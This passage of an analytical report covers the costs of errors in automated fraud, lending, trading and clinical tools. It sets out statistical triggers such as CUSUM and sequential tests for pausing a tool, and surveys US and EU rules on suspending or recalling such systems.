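| AXA Rosenberg | 29 to 31 months | Clients complained about industry risks | $217 million |
| Two Sigma | 21 months | Employees recognized the weakness by March 2019 | $165 million in the funds that fell short |

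All four firms had a warning that could have reduced the loss. At AXA Rosenberg, written policy even required staff to tell senior management about control failures that had cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. An approver should ask who receives a warning, whether that person can stop the model, and who else hears about the warning if they don't stop it.

### Blocked payments and refused loans

Most errors in fraud detection and lending are far smaller than these. A bank that blocks an honest customer's payment may lose only the cost of a phone call. The customer is usually just inconvenienced, but the harm can be severe if the customer is a small firm that then misses its payroll or cannot pay a key supplier.

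Reliable public figures on how often fraud tools block honest payments are hard to find, so most numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, as in the card data that Singh and colleagues used, and a tool stops 80% of the fraud but wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest payments. In a million payments, it stops 1,360 frauds and blocks about 5,000 honest payments, nearly four for every fraud it stops. Its overall accuracy is still about 99.5%.

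Each fraud stopped saves the bank $100, and each false alarm costs the bank $4 and the customer $5 of time. One false alarm in 1,000 also causes a severe loss of $30,000. The table shows the result per million payments in two cases. In the first, customers wait days for the bank to release a payment. In the second, they can release it themselves within a minute, which prevents four of the five severe losses.

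| | Slow release | Quick release |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses prevented | $136,000 | $136,000 |
| Bank's cost of false alarms | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Customers' lost time | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Severe losses to customers | −$150,000 | −$30,000 |
| Net value | −$59,000 | $61,000 |

The fraud detector is equally accurate in both columns. The bank gains $116,000 either way, so it has no financial reason to offer the quicker release. When everyone's gains and losses are counted, the tool is worth using only with quick release, which would be worth up to $120,000 per million payments, or 12 cents per payment.

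A lender can also wrongly refuse many applicants even when its rule is profitable. In the earlier loan example, the lender earned $600 from a borrower who repaid and lost $5,000 on a default, so it refused anyone whose risk of default was above 10.7%. If 1,000 applicants each had a 14% risk, the lender would refuse them all, although 860 would have repaid.

Refusing these applicants saves the lender $184,000. But in that example, an applicant who would have repaid loses $900 when refused, while one who would have defaulted avoids a $2,000 loss. Overall, the refusals cost the applicants $494,000, which is $310,000 more than the lender saves. The harm could be much greater if even nine of the 860 who would have repaid lose a business because they cannot borrow. A lender could estimate how many refusals are mistaken by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its standard, with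 loans small enough that a default would not ruin them.

Debt collection may be riskier still. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals in April where AI brings the highest risk of harm to customers or trouble with regulators. Collections and recovery drew 35% of responses, and credit risk and underwriting drew 25%. These are opinions, not error rates, but the concern about collections is plausible because people behind on their debts have little money to absorb a mistake, and collections rules give them fewer protections than the rules for loan decisions.

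### AI investors in a simulated fund

There is less evidence about AI systems that invest by themselves. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin article, reports a simulation of a mutual fund whose investors were all AI systems. Each investor chose whether to keep or redeem its shares. If too many redeemed, a fund that would otherwise have survived could fail, much as a bank can in a run.

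The investors that used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone leaving. Large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation, never redeemed from a strong fund, but their decisions were hard to predict when the fund's condition was intermediate.

The Q-learning investors had learned too much from bad experiences. In a simplified version of the method, an investor updates its estimate of an action's value like this:

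New estimate = old estimate + a × (payoff − old estimate)

where a is the learning rate. Suppose an investor values staying at 1.5 and redeeming at 1, and its learning rate is 0.5. If the fund defaults and pays nothing, the estimate for staying falls to 0.75. Redeeming now looks better, so the investor leaves, and it seldom stays long enough afterwards to discover that staying usually pays more. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after a remark by Mark Twain about a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

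The language models instead failed to coordinate at intermediate levels, where economic theory allows investors to all stay or all redeem, depending on what they expect the others to do. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. When each model also received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their predictions became more alike and they took the same action. The extra information did not change the Q-learning investors' behaviour.

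Making AI investors more predictable does not necessarily make a fund safer, since they could all decide to redeem. The simulation shows why testing one investor at a time is not enough, because a single redemption costs a strong fund little, but the fund could be forced to sell its assets at once if every investor redeems. The simulation leaves out much of what happens in real markets, so it gives no probability of an AI-driven run. Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could limit the damage from such a run.

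Vendors' blogs sometimes describe "flash crashes" supposedly caused by AI agents. An approver should treat such an event as unproven and leave it out of any estimate of p unless a regulator or a major news organization confirms it. The confirmed crash of May 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from the value of US shares, happened long before today's AI agents existed.

### How many banks can stop a model

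American Banker covered the same Wolters Kluwer survey under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The headline suggests that these banks have no way to shut down a faulty model (a kill switch) or report its failure.

Survey respondents named the part of AI incident response for which their institution was least prepared. They were not asked whether their bank had a kill switch. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill switches, a total of 72%. The other 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks on the model.

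Respondents had to choose the weakest of four areas, so neither 72% nor 34% measures how many banks lack a kill switch. The answers would have added up to 100% even if every bank had been excellent at all four. Respondents might choose the kill switch even if their bank has a working one, or choose reporting even if it has no switch. They were also individual employees, some of whom may have worked at the same bank.

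The misreading may have started with the publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2026), whose press release reworded the 34% as people saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance services to banks, so it benefits if they worry about their controls. The survey is still reasonable evidence that many bank staff are uneasy about stopping and reporting failures.

A better survey would ask when each bank last stopped a live model in a test, how long that took and what handled the work in the meantime. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that an off switch nobody has tested in production is not a control. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned that suddenly shutting down a payment or fraud system can itself cause an incident if the bank has no fallback.

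## Setting a rule for pausing or restricting a system

A firm that can switch a tool off still has to decide when to do so, and the middle of an incident is a bad time to decide. The people who chose the tool will look for reasons to keep it running, while a frightened manager may switch it off after one unlucky error. Nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its sepsis tool, but a firm that relies on complaints will miss harm that staff don't see.

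A trigger is a predefined count, rate or event that causes a restriction or pause. Before launch, the operator should decide what to count, which triggers to use, who can stop the tool, what will replace it, which milder responses to try and what must happen before a restart.

### What to count

The main count should include every confirmed severe error, even if somebody caught it. An overdose that a pharmacist intercepts is as much evidence about the tool as one that reaches a patient. Deaths and injuries need a separate count because they can rise when reviewers become less careful, even if the tool makes no more errors than before.

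A small random audit finds too few severe errors to supply the main count. If a tool makes one severe error in 2,000 uses and staff recheck 100 uses a week, they will find a severe error about once every 20 weeks. The operator also needs evidence that can come from any use, such as pharmacists' corrections, complaints and automatic dose checks. These mostly reveal errors of commission. To find omissions, staff can search later records for events the tool should have prevented, such as an emergency admission soon after an all-clear.

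The operator also has to limit how long reviewers can take to confirm an error. If the review committee meets once a month, the tool could reach the threshold for a pause or restriction weeks before anyone knows. As a safeguard, the operator can count any report still unresolved after two working days as confirmed until reviewers reject it.

### A trigger for 5,000 uses a week

Suppose people use a tool 5,000 times a week. The operator can accept one severe error in 10,000 uses but not one in 2,000. We would expect half an error a week from a tool with the acceptable rate (the good tool) and 2.5 from one with the unacceptable rate (the bad tool). If errors are independent, the probability of exactly k errors in a week is

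P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ is the expected number. The table shows how three possible triggers would perform.

| Pause after | Good weeks with a false pause | False pauses per year | Average time to catch the bad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in a week | 9.0% | 4.7 | 1.4 weeks |
| 3 errors in a week | 1.4% | 0.75 | 2.2 weeks |
| 4 errors in a week | 0.2% | 0.09 | 4.1 weeks |

A false pause in 1.4% of weeks gives the good tool a 53% chance of at least one false pause in a year. A trigger of four errors lowers that chance to 9%, but the bad tool would then have an 11% chance of still running after eight weeks.

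The trigger is suitable only for the conditions the operator calculated it for. If use doubles to 10,000 a week, the three-error trigger will pause the good tool in 8% of weeks. If staff notice only half of the severe errors, the same trigger will take an average of 7.6 weeks to pause the bad tool instead of 2.2. Clustered errors also cause more false pauses than the table shows, although a cluster may be a sign of a recurring fault.

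### The cost of each mistake

To choose between the triggers, the operator has to estimate the cost of pausing a good tool and the cost of running a bad one. Suppose each use is worth $20 and each severe error costs $100,000 on average, including errors that someone catches. A tool then breaks even at one severe error in 5,000 uses. The good tool gains $10 per use, or $50,000 a week, and the bad tool loses $30 per use, or $150,000 a week. If staff investigate for two weeks during each pause, a false pause costs $100,000.

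| Pause after | Cost of false pauses per year | Cost each time the tool goes bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in a week | $469,000 | $210,000 |
| 3 errors in a week | $75,000 | $329,000 |
| 4 errors in a week | $9,000 | $619,000 |

Pausing the tool after three errors instead of four costs about $66,000 more a year in false pauses but saves $290,000 each time the tool goes bad. Three is therefore the better trigger if the tool goes bad more often than about once every four and a half years. A trigger of two is better than three only if the tool goes bad more than three times a year. Three is probably the right choice for an operator whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months, while four may suit a tool that rarely changes.

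False pauses also harm patients. Suppose $12 of the $20 benefit comes from harm the tool prevents and $8 from saved staff time. During a two-week false pause, patients lose $120,000 of protection but avoid one severe error that would have caused $100,000 of harm, so they are $20,000 worse off. The operator loses $80,000 of staff time.

The operator's own costs are a poor basis for setting the trigger. Each week the bad tool keeps running, patients lose $190,000 and the operator saves $40,000 in staff time, so an operator that considered only its staff costs would never pause the tool.

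### Adding up evidence across weeks

A weekly count does not include errors from earlier weeks. A tool that makes two severe errors every week for ten weeks never reaches a trigger of three, even though 20 errors in 50,000 uses is four times the acceptable rate. The chance that the good tool would make that many errors in ten weeks is about one in three million.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this problem by keeping a running score:

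New score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this week's errors − 1)

The operator pauses the tool when the score reaches a limit, such as 4. A tool with two errors every week would score 1, 2, 3 and then 4, so it would be paused in the fourth week. The formula subtracts 1 each week, which is between the 0.5 weekly errors expected from the good tool and the 2.5 expected from the bad one, so the score tends to fall for the good tool and rise for the bad one. The score cannot fall below zero, because a long good record could then hide a new fault for months.

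| Rule | Average time between false pauses | Time to catch 1 error in 2,000 | Time to catch 1 error in 3,333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in a week | 70 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 3 | 174 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| 4 errors in a week | 571 weeks | 4.1 weeks | 15.2 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 4 | 633 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 7.7 weeks |

The CUSUM with a limit of 4 is better than the four-error trigger in every column. Its advantage is largest for a tool that makes one error in 3,333 uses. Such a tool does more harm than good but seldom makes four errors in one week.

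A trial period that must end in approval or rejection calls for a different method, the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each use, the evaluator compares how likely the results so far would be at each of the two error rates. For this tool, the score is approximately

Score = errors × ln 5 − uses × 0.0004

Each error adds ln 5, or about 1.61, to the score because an error is five times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the lower rate. To keep the chance of each kind of mistake at about 5%, the evaluator rejects the tool if the score reaches 2.94 and accepts it if the score falls to −2.94. Three errors in the first 4,700 uses would lead to rejection, while about 7,400 uses without an error would lead to acceptance. A test of fixed size would need about 18,000 uses for similar protection. Acceptance shows only that the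 results fit the lower rate much better than the unacceptable one. After 7,400 uses without an error, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 2,500.

Clinical trials have a related problem, because each time a committee checks the data, it has another chance to be misled by luck. If it makes five equally spaced checks and stops at any result significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Pocock's boundary keeps the overall chance at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at every check. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary sets the threshold at about 0.000005 for the first check and 0.04 for the last, so it rarely stops a trial on early results.

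The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is a poor model for an AI tool. It assumes a planned end, which most deployments don't have, and it requires the strongest evidence at the start, when a new fault is most likely. Hospitals would do better to copy two other practices of trial committees. Committee members are usually independent of the people running the trial, and they often stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would require to stop it for benefit.

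### When one event should be enough

Suppose people have used a diagnostic tool 100,000 times when the hospital learns that one of its errors killed a patient. If the tool's true rate is one death in a million uses, the chance of at least one death by now is 9.5%. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 99.995%. A hospital that previously had a 10% suspicion that the higher rate was true should now raise it to

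(0.1 × 0.99995) / (0.1 × 0.99995 + 0.9 × 0.095) ≈ 54%

Whether 54% justifies a pause depends on the tool's benefit. Suppose the benefit is $200 per use, mostly because the tool prevents other deaths, and the hospital values each death at $10 million. Before the news, the expected cost of deaths was $109 per use, so the tool was worth using. The expected cost is now $543 per use, so the hospital should pause the tool. If the event had been an injury valued at $1 million, the expected cost would be $54 per use and the hospital could keep using the tool.

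The 54% figure applies when the hospital knows of one death and nobody has looked for others. At a rate of one in 10,000, about ten deaths would be expected. If a thorough search finds no more, the suspicion falls to about 0.06%, well below the original 10%, and the hospital can restart the tool. Looking for other deaths is therefore the most urgent job during the pause. The search must be able to find them, which is difficult if the error was an omission and the deaths looked natural.

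A death early in a tool's use is much stronger evidence. If the death happens on the thousandth use, the same 10% suspicion rises to 91%. One death is therefore a better reason to pause a new tool, or a new version of an old one, than to pause one with a long record.

Reporting delays make a tool more dangerous than its error count indicates. If a death takes four weeks to come to light, a tool used 5,000 times a week will be used 20,000 more times in the meantime. At a rate of one death per 10,000 uses, those uses may already have caused two more deaths. In the earlier example, the same delay would raise the average time to catch the bad tool from 2.2 weeks to 6.2, and the cost from $329,000 to about $929,000. Unlike changing the trigger, counting intercepted errors could remove the delay, because staff notice those errors the same day.

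The cause of an error can matter more than any of these probabilities. If yesterday's update made a tool read a drug's dose in micrograms as milligrams, the 100,000 uses before the update don't show that the tool is safe now, and the next patient who takes the drug is in danger. One confirmed error is then enough to justify pausing the tool, even if a pharmacist caught it. The same is true of a trading system that has begun to repeat its orders, as Knight Capital's did. If the tool instead overlooked an extremely rare combination of illnesses, the hospital may only need to stop using it for patients who have that combination.

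A tool should be paused when an error it made probably contributed to a patient's death, and somebody should make that judgement within hours. Pausing it after any death would be too strict, because an intensive care unit would have to do so almost daily.

### Who can stop the tool, and what replaces it

Amoei and colleagues recommend naming people who can pause a clinical tool and requiring them to order a new audit after any important version change or safety signal. Stopping the tool should be easier than restarting it. Any senior person on duty could be allowed to stop it, but a restart should need approval from someone whose budget or bonus does not depend on the tool. Management should also promise in writing not to punish anyone for a pause that proves unnecessary. Otherwise, a nurse or trader who knows that a pause costs $100,000 may wait for another error before stopping the tool.

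The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to ensure that compliance staff can always reach the people who can cancel the firm's orders. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk team that does not report to that trader must monitor it in real time. The firm must also set a maximum number of times an algorithm can repeat a strategy, after which the system switches itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Trading needs an automatic stop because losses can grow faster than people can discuss them, but a clinic that renews prescriptions usually has time for a person to decide whether to stop the system.

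A pause also needs a fallback. If each of 5,000 weekly renewals takes a clinician three minutes, a full pause creates 250 hours of work a week, enough for six or seven full-time staff. If the clinic has staff for only 3,000 renewals a week, 4,000 patients will be waiting after two weeks. It could plan to give short emergency supplies and start with patients whose medicine is about to run out. Rushed staff also make severe errors, so a badly prepared pause could do more harm than leaving the tool running.

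The clinic should practise pausing the system before it needs to. The EU trading regulation requires firms to test their continuity plans every year and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. It also requires a plan for handling the orders and investments the algorithm leaves behind.

### Milder responses and restarting

A full pause is often unnecessary. The operator of the tool with 5,000 weekly uses could combine the CUSUM score with a few other signals.

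| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The score reaches 2 | A second person reviews all high-risk cases |
| Severe errors cluster around one drug or patient group | Staff handle those cases without the tool |
| One severe error has a cause that could repeat at once | The operator switches off the affected function immediately |
| The score reaches 4, or an error probably contributed to a death | The operator pauses the whole tool |

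The good tool's score reaches 2 about once every 46 weeks, while the bad tool's reaches it after an average of 1.9 weeks. Extra review would therefore be rare for a good tool and start early for a bad one. Restricting a tool also makes sense when the evidence is unclear. Amoei and colleagues advise the hospital to review more cases or restrict the tool when the confidence interval from an audit of shared errors includes the limit.

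The conditions for restarting depend on whether investigators find the cause. If they do, the developer can fix it and test the tool on the cases that failed and on many new ones of the same kind. If they don't, the operator can run the tool in the background while staff make the decisions. By the rule of three, 6,000 cases without a severe error would show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, and the clinic would have that many in little more than a week, but the good tool would fail this test 45% of the time. A fairer condition is no more than one severe error in 9,500 cases, which the good tool would meet 75% of the time and the bad tool only 5%.

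After the restart, the operator can set the CUSUM score to 2 instead of 0. If the tool is still bad, the score will reach 4 in an average of 2.0 weeks rather than 3.2. If it is good, the average time to the next false pause falls only from 633 weeks to 605.

### Rules for banks

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), advises banks to compare a model's results with actual outcomes and to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if its errors exceed the bank's own limits. It sets no figure for those limits and doesn't require a bank to suspend a model that exceeds them. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks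 the law.

SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so a bank that uses a language model to assess loans must choose its own controls. It does cover other AI models, such as a conventional credit-scoring system. Its definition of a model also leaves out software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or financial theory, so it would probably not cover an order router like Knight's. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

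### Rules for trading

The US market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), legally requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule applies to orders from both AI and people, but brokers set their own limits.

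A broker must be able to justify the limits it sets. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticizes firms for setting unreasonable limits, failing to document why they chose them and changing them during the day without proper approval. It recommends hard blocks, which stop an order outright, for bond trades that would exceed a limit. For soft blocks, which staff can release, it recommends that staff record their reasons and that a supervisor check them.

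The EU trading regulation requires firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Every year, firms must also test their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, but it chooses most of the limits for doing so. Cancelling orders cannot reverse completed trades, so it would not have recovered Knight's losses. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for instance if a technical fault prevents the member from doing so.

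In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing on algorithmic trading that also discusses AI (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing is meant to make national supervisors more consistent but is not binding.

These controls apply mainly to one firm at a time. If many firms' AI agents react to the same event in the same way, each could stay within its own limits while the market collapses. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank was running simulations with other central banking bodies to see what makes AI traders behave alike. That work could also explore whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop all trading when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She did not propose a rule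 or a threshold. A market-wide stop would give people time to find the fault, but it would also prevent investors from selling when they urgently need to, and some might rush to sell before it began.

### Rules for medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers start most medical device recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one. A recall doesn't always remove the device from use, since it can be a software correction. The FDA's most serious recall category covers devices with a "reasonable probability" of causing serious harm or death, which the agency doesn't define as a number. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally report it within ten working days.

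Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed device manufacturers to seek approval for future changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test them and how well the device must perform. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. The plan may contain exact performance limits, but the manufacturer proposes them. These limits determine whether the manufacturer can release an update, not when a hospital must stop using the device.

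### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes the most direct duty to stop using a system. The duty applies to organizations that use "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical and credit tools. If an organization has reason to think that using such a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Act sets no number or rate of errors that triggers this duty. Banks can meet the related monitoring duty by following EU financial rules on internal governance.

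The duty to suspend is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed most of the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponed rules will apply to credit tools from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore use an older, unchanged tool for years without this duty.

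The Act does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* generally gives suppliers up to 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, and two days for widespread violations and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, these reports cover only violations of fundamental rights, since device law has its own system for reporting injuries. The reporting article has not been postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system have, so the reporting requirement probably has little effect yet.

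Until they have told the authorities about an incident, suppliers must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A hospital or bank that pauses a tool should save the logs and the exact software version before anyone installs a fix. Users must tell the supplier about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

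| Rule | Numbers it gives | Who sets the error rate or loss limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | None for stopping a model | The bank | Non-binding, and excludes generative and agentic AI |
| US market access rule | Yearly review | The broker | Binding |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Alerts within 5 seconds, tests at twice peak volume | The trading firm | Binding |
| FDA recalls and change plans | Reports within 10 working days | The manufacturer proposes limits for updates | Recall reports binding, change plans optional |
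| EU AI Act | Reports within 2, 10 or 15 days | Nobody, since the Act refers only to "risk" | Duty to suspend starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |

None of these rules sets an error rate at which an operator must stop using an AI tool, and for good reason. The right rate depends on the tool's benefit and on what would happen without it. A single legal limit could ban a tool that treats people who have no doctor, while allowing one that saves a few minutes and occasionally causes a death.

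Operators that choose their own limits may set them too leniently, especially if patients or customers bear the losses. FINRA's approach to brokers is a reasonable compromise. Each firm chooses its own limit, but it has to write down why the limit is reasonable and get approval before changing it, and an inspector can challenge it. Health regulators could require the same of hospitals without calculating a break-even rate for every tool.
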